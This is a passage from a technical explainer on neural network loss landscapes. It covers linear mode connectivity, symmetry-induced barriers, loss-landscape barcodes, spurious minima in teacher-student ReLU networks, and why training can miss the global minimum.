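This is the strongest evidence that symmetries cause barriers on straight lines, since it comes from changing the suspected cause and observing the effect. It isn't conclusive, because a modified architecture may differ from the original in other ways that matter. The result is consistent with that of Ito and colleagues, because symmetries can cause the barrier at ordinary widths even if very wide networks avoid it by using separate directions.

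Removing symmetries can make successful runs easier to connect, but it doesn't necessarily make an optimum easier to reach, because it can also leave fewer solutions to find. In the earlier example, the mask gave each of two neurons a fixed input, which removed the permuted copies of solutions and left far fewer balanced starts with a solution available.

### Barriers that permutation doesn't explain

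Rescaling can create a barrier of any height on the straight line between two minima. In the one-neuron network, $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ are both global minima. Their midpoint is $(5.5, 0.55)$, where the network outputs about 3 and the loss is about 2. If we replace the second minimum with $(100, 0.01)$, the loss at the midpoint is about 300. All three minima lie on the same curve, so they are in the same connected component.

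Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove that, for a large class of networks with squared error, the barrier between two global minima in the same component can be arbitrarily high. The result holds if the last hidden layer uses an activation such as leaky ReLU and the network can fit the data perfectly. Under a mild extra condition, it holds even if we may reorder the neurons of the last hidden layer. The theorem doesn't cover reordering the other layers as well.

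Such extreme pairs are unlikely in practice because two runs with the same initialisation scheme usually start with similar imbalances, which change slowly in ordinary training. We could also remove this kind of barrier by rescaling both networks' neurons to the same imbalances before drawing the line. Zhao and colleagues prove that if two minima differ only by rescaling the last two layers and their weights are bounded, the barrier is bounded too.

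They also relate the barrier to the curvature of the minima. Suppose a curve of minima with curvature at most $\kappa$ joins two points at distance $D$. According to their theorem, the straight line between the points stays within about $\kappa D^2/8$ of a minimum when $\kappa D$ is small. This holds only if the curve is short, a condition the theorem omits. For example, a large horseshoe-shaped curve bends gently and its ends can be close together, but the midpoint between the ends is $D/2$ from the curve, much farther than the bound allows.

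Networks can also have a barrier between them because they have learned different things. Networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights are often linearly connected without first matching their neurons, presumably because the neurons keep the same order. But Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found that linear connectivity can fail even between fine-tuned language models, and that models that are not linearly connected generalise by different strategies. A different order of neurons is an unlikely cause when the models share their starting weights. No function-preserving transformation can turn one strategy into another, so accounting for every symmetry might not remove such a barrier.

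### Can the choice of optimiser decide the component?

Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a two-layer ReLU network with two hidden neurons, two optimisers can be biased towards different global minima that no zero-loss path connects. They compare AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of each update across directions.

Their training inputs come in opposite pairs, $x$ and $-x$, and every desired output is nonzero. A ReLU neuron without a bias can't be active on both members of a pair, so one of the two neurons must be active on $x$ and the other on $-x$. In the smallest case, the inputs are $1$ and $-1$ and both desired outputs are 1. One neuron needs a positive incoming weight and the other a negative one. For the neurons to swap roles along a continuous path, some incoming weight has to pass through zero. At that moment the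 network outputs zero on at least one of the two inputs, so the loss, half the sum of the squared errors, is at least 0.5.

With one pair of inputs, the two separate solutions are permuted copies of each other. With $d$ pairs, there are $2^d$ ways to divide the inputs between the neurons, and most aren't permuted copies of one another. Earlier results show that if AdamW converges, no weight can exceed a limit set by the weight decay. Muon instead limits how much a whole weight matrix can stretch its input. Zhang and colleagues construct a dataset on which these two limits favour different divisions. With suitable weight decay, every path from any zero-loss solution that satisfies AdamW's limit to any that satisfies Muon's reaches a loss of at least 0.5.

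Both optimisers reach the global minimum here, because both sets of solutions have zero loss. The example shows only that the optimiser can influence which component a successful run ends in. Zhang and colleagues saw no such separation in GPT-2 models with about 50 million parameters. A path with one bend connected an AdamW solution to a Muon solution, and the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they report.

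### Measuring obstacles with barcodes

Barannikov and colleagues tried to measure directly how hard it is to leave a local minimum. From a minimum $p$, consider all paths to points with lower loss. Each path has a highest point, and the lowest of these heights is

$$h_p = \min_{\gamma}\,\max_{t}\, L(\gamma(t)).$$

Each minimum $p$ has a bar from its loss $L(p)$ to $h_p$, the lowest loss that a path from $p$ must climb to before it can reach a lower point. If a minimum has loss 0.3 and every path to a lower point must climb to at least 1, its bar has length 0.7. The global minimum has a bar of infinite length, because no point is lower. The bars form the barcode of the loss function. A loss function without such barriers has only the infinite bar.

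To estimate the barcode, the researchers train several networks and join each pair by a line of points. They then move the points to reduce the loss, but only at right angles to the path, so that the points don't slide towards its ends. For each network, they record the lowest peak loss among the paths to networks with lower loss. One experiment used five image classifiers with 17 million parameters each, and training a path took as much computation as training a network.

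In fully connected networks with two to eight layers of 32 neurons, the bars became shorter and lower as depth increased. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, they were lower when the network had more channels or layers. This agrees with the theorems and matching experiments in which wider networks had fewer or lower barriers.

The bars also differed between networks with the same training loss. The researchers trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10 either with a constant low learning rate or with a higher one that they gradually lowered. Both groups reached almost zero training loss, but the first had a test accuracy of 67% and the second 76%. The loss had to rise higher along the paths from the first group.

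These estimates can be wrong in both directions. The true bars may be shorter, because the algorithm can miss a better path and a permuted copy of the other network may be easier to reach. But the barcode also omits any minimum that none of the sampled runs ended in.

Even an exact barcode would not show the barrier that fixed signs create. In the two-neuron experiment of Nurisso and colleagues, a path of non-increasing loss leads from the trapped run to a global minimum, so the run's bar has length zero, even though gradient flow can't follow that path.

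### Solutions that training never reaches

In their review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) describe the loss landscape as wide, connected valleys rather than separate basins. The experiments support this picture for the solutions that training reaches, but those may be a small and unusual part of all minima. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed weights by hand for which no permutation gives linear connectivity, in the same landscape as the weights that SGD finds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that straight lines often connect solutions in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the minima, and they cite evidence that other optimisers find less connected ones.

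The selection is stricter still, because the usual definition of linear mode connectivity requires both networks to have about the same loss. A pair doesn't qualify if one run succeeds and the other gets stuck at a much higher loss. Researchers could therefore find that all their successful runs are connected even if half of all starts had failed.

Training also usually could not follow a low-loss path between two trained networks. On the curve of minima from $(2, 0.5)$ to $(0.5, 2)$, for example, the imbalance changes from $3.75$ to $-3.75$, but gradient flow would keep it constant. To measure how often training fails to reach a global minimum, we have to include failed runs and compare their final loss with the lowest loss the architecture can attain.

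## When does training miss the global minimum, and are symmetries the cause?

Some theorems guarantee that gradient flow reaches a global minimum, and others prove that it doesn't. They don't contradict each other, because they assume different widths, data and initial weights.

### Guarantees for very wide networks

The best-known guarantees cover very wide networks whose weights barely move. Let $r_i = f(x_i) - y_i$ be the error on example $i$. Under half the mean squared error, gradient flow changes the errors at the rate

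$$\frac{dr_i}{dt} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} K_{ij}\,r_j, \qquad K_{ij} = \nabla f(x_i)\cdot\nabla f(x_j),$$

where the gradients are taken with respect to the weights. The matrix $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above some $\kappa > 0$, the loss shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-2\kappa t/N}$ and so goes to zero.

$K$ generally changes as the weights change, but it stays almost constant in a very wide network with suitably scaled weights, because many tiny weight changes add up to the required change in the output. Boursier and colleagues call this the lazy regime and describe its dynamics as nearly convex. The conserved imbalances don't obstruct training in this regime, because no output weight needs to change sign.

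Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models*, allow the neurons to move far and treat infinitely many of them as a cloud of points. They prove that if gradient flow converges, it converges to a global minimum, provided the initial cloud has a property they call "separation".

A sphere of neurons around the origin can change shape but can't tear, like the neuron cloud that Yang and colleagues describe. Gradient flow also keeps the neurons away from the origin, so some remain in every direction. As long as the loss is above its minimum, adding a neuron in some direction would lower it, and the neurons already there grow. The same continuity that traps a pathological neuron therefore guarantees that training reaches the global minimum here. The sphere also contains output weights of both signs, so it doesn't matter if some can't change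 sign.

The theorem doesn't say how many neurons are enough. In Chizat and Bach's simulations, fairly small numbers already behaved as the theory predicts.

### Small starts and orthogonal inputs

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues for orthogonal inputs requires tiny, balanced initial weights and suitable neurons of both signs, but not a wide network. With tiny weights the network's output is close to zero, so at first the errors hardly change. During this phase each neuron turns quickly but grows slowly. Turning takes a time independent of the initial scale $\lambda$, while growing to ordinary size takes a time proportional to $\ln(1/\lambda)$. The neurons therefore line up along a few directions before they contribute much to the output, which is known as early alignment.

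In their setting, suitable neurons with positive output weights turn towards

$$D_+ = \frac1N\sum_{y_i > 0} y_i x_i.$$

The inputs are orthogonal and have length 1, so $D_+ \cdot x_i = y_i/N$ for every example with a positive desired output. A neuron that points along $D_+$ gives outputs in the right proportions and only has to grow. Neurons with negative output weights do the same for the negative examples. The two groups grow one after the other, and the loss levels off near a saddle between the two periods of growth.

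### When early alignment does harm

Alignment does harm when a single direction can't fit all the positive examples. Take the inputs $-1$, $0$ and $1$ with desired outputs $1.2$, $1$ and $1.2$, and give each hidden neuron a bias. Three neurons can fit these examples exactly, because the function

$$1 + 0.2\max(0, x) + 0.2\max(0, -x)$$

has the right values, and a neuron with only a bias can supply the constant.

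Suppose a network of any width starts with tiny balanced weights. If we count the bias as a second input, the inputs are $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The middle input has a positive inner product with each of the other two, and their inner product with each other is zero. So while the network's output is close to zero, a neuron with a positive output weight that is active on one example soon becomes active on all three, and a neuron with a negative output weight becomes inactive on all three.

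From then on, the surviving neurons are active on every example, so the network can only fit a straight line to the examples. The best line is the constant $1.133$, with a mean squared error of $0.0089$. Small changes to the weights still give a straight line on these examples, so training has reached a spurious local minimum. Extra neurons don't help, as long as the initial weights are small enough for the alignment to finish before the neurons grow.

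Neither symmetry explains this failure, because the perfect fit needs only three neurons with positive output weights, which a wide network almost certainly has. Boursier and Flammarion's 2024 paper also gives an example of overparameterised networks ending at a spurious stationary point. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* proves that one-hidden-layer ReLU networks have infinitely many spurious local minima on almost all practical datasets.

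For a single neuron, the same alignment leads to the best possible fit. In *Support Vectors and Gradient Dynamics of Single-Neuron ReLU Networks*, Lee, Sim and Ye (2022) fix the output weight at 1 and assume positive target outputs and two-dimensional inputs with no negative coordinates. They prove that gradient flow from a tiny initialisation reaches the global minimum if the initial gradient meets a sign condition. After a rotation, the three examples satisfy the assumptions on the data, and the best fit for one neuron is the same constant, $1.133$.

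Alignment can also be temporary. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* studies a two-neuron network that learns the sum of two ReLU neurons at an angle of at most 90°, with normally distributed inputs. From a small initialisation, both neurons first turn towards the direction halfway between the two targets. The point where they align is a saddle, and from typical initialisations they later separate and find one target each. Because the inputs are normally distributed, some always lie near the point where a neuron switches on, so a slight turn of the neuron changes the loss. In the three-example network, no input lies there, and nothing separates the neurons.

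### Learning from a teacher of the same size

To measure how often training fails, researchers often train a "student" network to match the outputs of a fixed "teacher" network. If the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the lowest possible loss is zero.

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used normally distributed inputs and teachers whose incoming weight vectors were orthogonal and had length 1. All output weights were fixed at 1. For every width from 6 to 20, they found a point with positive loss where gradient descent almost stopped, and proved with exact computer arithmetic that a spurious local minimum lay nearby. With fewer than six neurons, gradient descent always seemed to reach the global minimum.

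In 1,000 random starts for each combination of widths, failures became more common as the networks grew. One extra student neuron made failures much rarer, and with two extra neurons none occurred in these runs.

*Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli, 2026) describes these minima. Some student neurons point away from the teacher neurons they should match, and the other student neurons adjust to cancel part of the resulting error, until the gradient is zero. The table shows where 10,000 random starts ended for a teacher with 17 neurons. The second column gives the number of ways to choose which teacher neurons have a reversed student neuron.

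| Reversed neurons | Ways to choose them | 17 student neurons | 18 student neurons | 19 student neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 1 | 13.1% | 59.3% | 99.6% |
| 1 | 17 | 27.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 136 | 29.1% | 2.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 680 | 18.9% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 2,380 | 7.6% | 9.0% | 0% |

The benefit of the second extra neuron is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate comparison of optimisers in the same paper, plain gradient descent succeeded in only 77.5% of runs with 19 neurons, but in 99.5% when it also trained the output weights.

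The fixed signs of the output weights can't cause these failures, since all output weights in the main experiment are 1, as in the teacher. There is no rescaling symmetry either, because training doesn't change the output weights. At equal width, training the output weights as well left the success rate at 13.2%.

Permuting the student's neurons doesn't explain the failures either, because it multiplies the number of global minima and the number of these spurious minima by the same factor, $17!$. But this task has a further symmetry, because the teacher's neurons are interchangeable and the inputs' normal distribution is the same in every direction. We can therefore permute the student's input coordinates as well as its neurons without changing the loss.

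Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field studied how the spurious minima behave under this larger symmetry. If the teacher's weight matrix is the identity, applying the same permutation to its rows and columns leaves it unchanged. Schneider (2025) calls the pattern they found "least symmetry breaking" in *Ubiquitous Symmetry at Critical Points Across Diverse Optimization Landscapes*, meaning that a spurious minimum keeps much of this symmetry. For example, a student with one reversed neuron may still be unchanged when we permute the other 16.

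The larger symmetry does affect the failure rate. Training fails so often partly because the inferior minima have many more copies than the global minimum. For each copy of the global minimum, there are 17 copies of the minimum with one reversed neuron and 136 of the minimum with two. Dividing the percentages by these numbers shows that a run is about eight times as likely to end at a given copy of the global minimum as at a given copy of the minimum with one reversed neuron.

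However, such minima can exist without exact symmetry. Safran and Shamir prove that they also exist for almost all teachers with random weights when the number of inputs is large enough. Liu (2026), in *A General Topological Symmetry Index for Critical Orbits*, credits Arjevani and Field with finding the widths at which certain saddles turn into local minima, and with proving that extra neurons can turn local minima back into saddles.

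### A spurious minimum at every width

For some teachers, extra width doesn't remove the spurious minima. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) construct a teacher with two inputs and three hidden neurons for which a spurious minimum exists at every student width from three upwards (*Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*). All output weights are positive in both networks. They also prove that at any critical point of this kind, the student's neurons have at most twice as many different directions as the teacher has neurons, which for this teacher means at most six, however wide the student is.

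Rescaling doesn't cause this result. The paper describes each neuron by its direction $w_i$ and its strength $s_i$, which is the output weight times the length of the incoming weight vector. Rescaling changes neither quantity, and the spurious minimum still exists when the network is described this way.

A linear skip connection removes it. This adds a trainable term $b \cdot x$ to the output of both networks. To see what it does, write ReLU as

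$$\max(0, z) = \tfrac12|z| + \tfrac12 z.$$

Without the skip, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L = L_{|\cdot|} + \tfrac18\Big\lVert \sum_i s_i w_i - \sum_k t_k v_k\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $t_k$ and $v_k$ are the teacher's strengths and directions, and $L_{|\cdot|}$ is the loss of the same networks with $\tfrac12|z|$ in place of ReLU. A change that lowers one part may raise the other. With the skip, $b$ can cancel the second part whatever the neurons do, so only the first part matters. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that no spurious minima with non-negative student output weights remain, provided that the student is at least as wide as the teacher, the teacher's output weights are positive, and its directions lie in one plane.

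The skip connection removes these minima while adding a symmetry. We can now reverse a neuron's incoming weights without changing the function, because

$$s\max(0, w\cdot x) + b\cdot x = s\max(0, -w\cdot x) + (b + s w)\cdot x.$$

A reversed neuron, the typical defect in the 17-neuron experiment, is then as good as a correct one. In this case, a network with more symmetry is easier to train.

### Neurons that leave the data

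With a finite dataset and trainable biases, the point where a neuron switches on can also end up beyond all the data. The neuron is then "out of bounds", and is either on for every example or off for every example. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) separates these failures from "interior" minima, in which every neuron still switches on or off somewhere within the data.

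They trained students on different kinds of teacher and counted a run as successful if its loss fell below $10^{-18}$. Students did best when the teacher's neurons pointed in very different directions and half of them had negative output weights. Students did worst when the teacher's neurons pointed in similar directions and their output weights all had the same sign. In those runs, the students' neurons also went out of bounds more often. Runs succeeded less often when the teacher had more neurons, and more often when there were more inputs.

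In a test with one student neuron and one teacher neuron, no run succeeded when the student's output weight started with the wrong sign. A negative imbalance can explain only some of these failures. With two inputs, normally distributed Xavier weights and no initial bias, about 63% of single neurons have a positive imbalance, so their output weights could change sign. Presumably many of these neurons become inactive on all the data before that happens.

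More students succeeded when the researchers trained the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly. They explain this by the output weights having time to correct their signs before the neurons go out of bounds. But the new learning rates also change the conserved quantity. If the output weight learns ten times as fast as the incoming weights and the hidden bias $b$ ten times as slowly, gradient flow conserves

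$$\lVert w\rVert^2 + 10b^2 - \tfrac{1}{10}a^2.$$

The output weight can cross zero unless this quantity is negative. For two inputs, four hidden neurons, Xavier weights and zero initial biases, the share of neurons for which it is negative falls from 33% to 5.5%. Part of the improvement could therefore come from removing the topological barrier. Replacing gradient flow with Adam didn't raise the success rate.

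### Examples on which no suitable neuron is active

A single ReLU neuron can miss the global minimum even if its output weight has the right sign. Suppose the output weight is fixed at 1, the inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and both targets are 1. From $w = (0.1, -0.1)$, the neuron has zero output and zero gradient on the second example, so training changes only the first weight. It ends at $(1, -0.1)$ and never fits the second example, although $(1, 1)$ would fit both.

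Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample of this kind in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*. In their simulations with high-dimensional random inputs, an example with a positive desired output that started inactive stayed inactive. They prove that gradient descent reaches a global minimum with high probability if every example starts active and the initial weights are small enough.

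The failure comes from ReLU's zero slope for negative inputs, not from a symmetry, and making the network wider usually prevents it. Each example needs only one neuron that is active on it and has an output weight of the right sign. Suppose there are 1,000 orthogonal inputs, all with positive desired outputs. If a network has ten neurons with positive output weights and random incoming weights, there is a 62% chance that at least one example activates none of them. With twenty such neurons, the chance is 0.1%.

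### Missing the exact minimum

In a two-layer network trained without weight decay, a neuron that starts inactive on every training example stays inactive under both SGD and Adam, because its gradient is zero throughout an open region of weight settings, as *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) points out.

Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) prove in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* that SGD and Adam fail to converge to global minimisers when training deep ReLU networks. However, a run that misses the exact minimum can still reach a very low loss.

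For example, let the target be $x^2$ for inputs spread evenly between $-1$ and $1$. A two-layer network with $n$ hidden neurons, hidden biases and an output bias computes a function with at most $n + 1$ straight pieces. For even $n$, the lowest mean squared error it can reach is

$$\frac{4}{45\,(n+1)^4}.$$

With no hidden neurons, this is the loss of the best constant, about 0.089. With ten, it is about $6 \times 10^{-6}$.

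If each neuron's incoming weight and bias are drawn from the same normal distribution centred on zero, each neuron has a 25% chance of starting inactive on the whole interval. A network with ten neurons then has a 94% chance of starting with at least one inactive neuron, which prevents training from reaching the global minimum. But if two neurons are inactive, the other eight can still reach a loss of $1.4 \times 10^{-5}$, which is more than twice the minimum but only 0.015% of the loss of the best constant function. As the network gets wider, the probability of missing the exact minimum approaches 1, but the loss that the remaining neurons could reach approaches zero.

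For straight-line targets, gradient descent almost never misses the global minimum by a very small amount. Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2022), in *Gradient descent provably escapes saddle points*, study two-layer ReLU networks with one input and an even number $n$ of hidden neurons. They prove that, for almost every starting point and step size, if gradient descent converges to a loss below $1/(n-1)^4$ of the best constant function's loss, the limiting loss is zero. With ten hidden neurons, the threshold is about 0.015% of the best constant function's loss.

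Sometimes the loss has no global minimum. *Deep ReLU Networks Can Fail the Best Approximation Property* (2026) constructs a continuous target for which this is true of a deep ReLU network. The loss can keep falling toward its limit, but only if the weights grow without bound. Something similar happens when a two-layer network is trained on a function that jumps from 0 to 1. The network $\max(0, kx) - \max(0, kx - 1)$ gets closer to the function as $k$ grows, but never matches it exactly. In such cases every run misses the global minimum, even if its final loss is arbitrarily close to that limit.

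### How much does the final loss depend on the random seed?

The random seed determines the initial weights and often the order of the training examples. If some seeds led to regions with much worse minima, the final loss should vary between runs. In the 17-neuron experiment, the final losses at equal width do vary, clustering at separate levels, one for each number of reversed neurons. With 19 student neurons, almost all runs in the main experiment reach the same level.

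Differences between seeds appear small in language models. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the PolyPythias, language models of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds per size. Training followed much the same course for most seeds, with a few outliers. These models are far smaller than current commercial ones.

Such agreement makes it unlikely that a few seeds end in much worse regions, but it doesn't show that the runs are close to a global minimum. In the three-example network, almost every run with a small enough initialisation ends at the same loss of 0.0089, although the global minimum has zero loss. Nobody knows the lowest loss a language model of a given size could reach, so we can't measure how far its training falls short.

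### Causes of failure compared

The table also includes two failures from earlier sections, pathological neurons and sign errors in sparse networks.

| Cause of failure | Is symmetry responsible? | Does width remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological neurons with the wrong output sign | Yes, through rescaling | Almost always, if the signs are random |
| Wrong signs in sparse networks | Partly | Extra connections help |
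| Reversed neurons in a student as wide as its teacher | It multiplies these minima but doesn't create them | One or two extra neurons remove most failures |
| The three-neuron teacher of Zimmermann and colleagues | No | No, but a linear skip connection does |
| Early alignment | No | Not if the initial weights are small enough |
| Neurons driven out of bounds | Partly at most | Not reliably |
| Examples on which no suitable neuron is active | No | Usually |
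| Neurons inactive on every example | No | No, but losing them costs less |
| No global minimum exists | No | Unknown |
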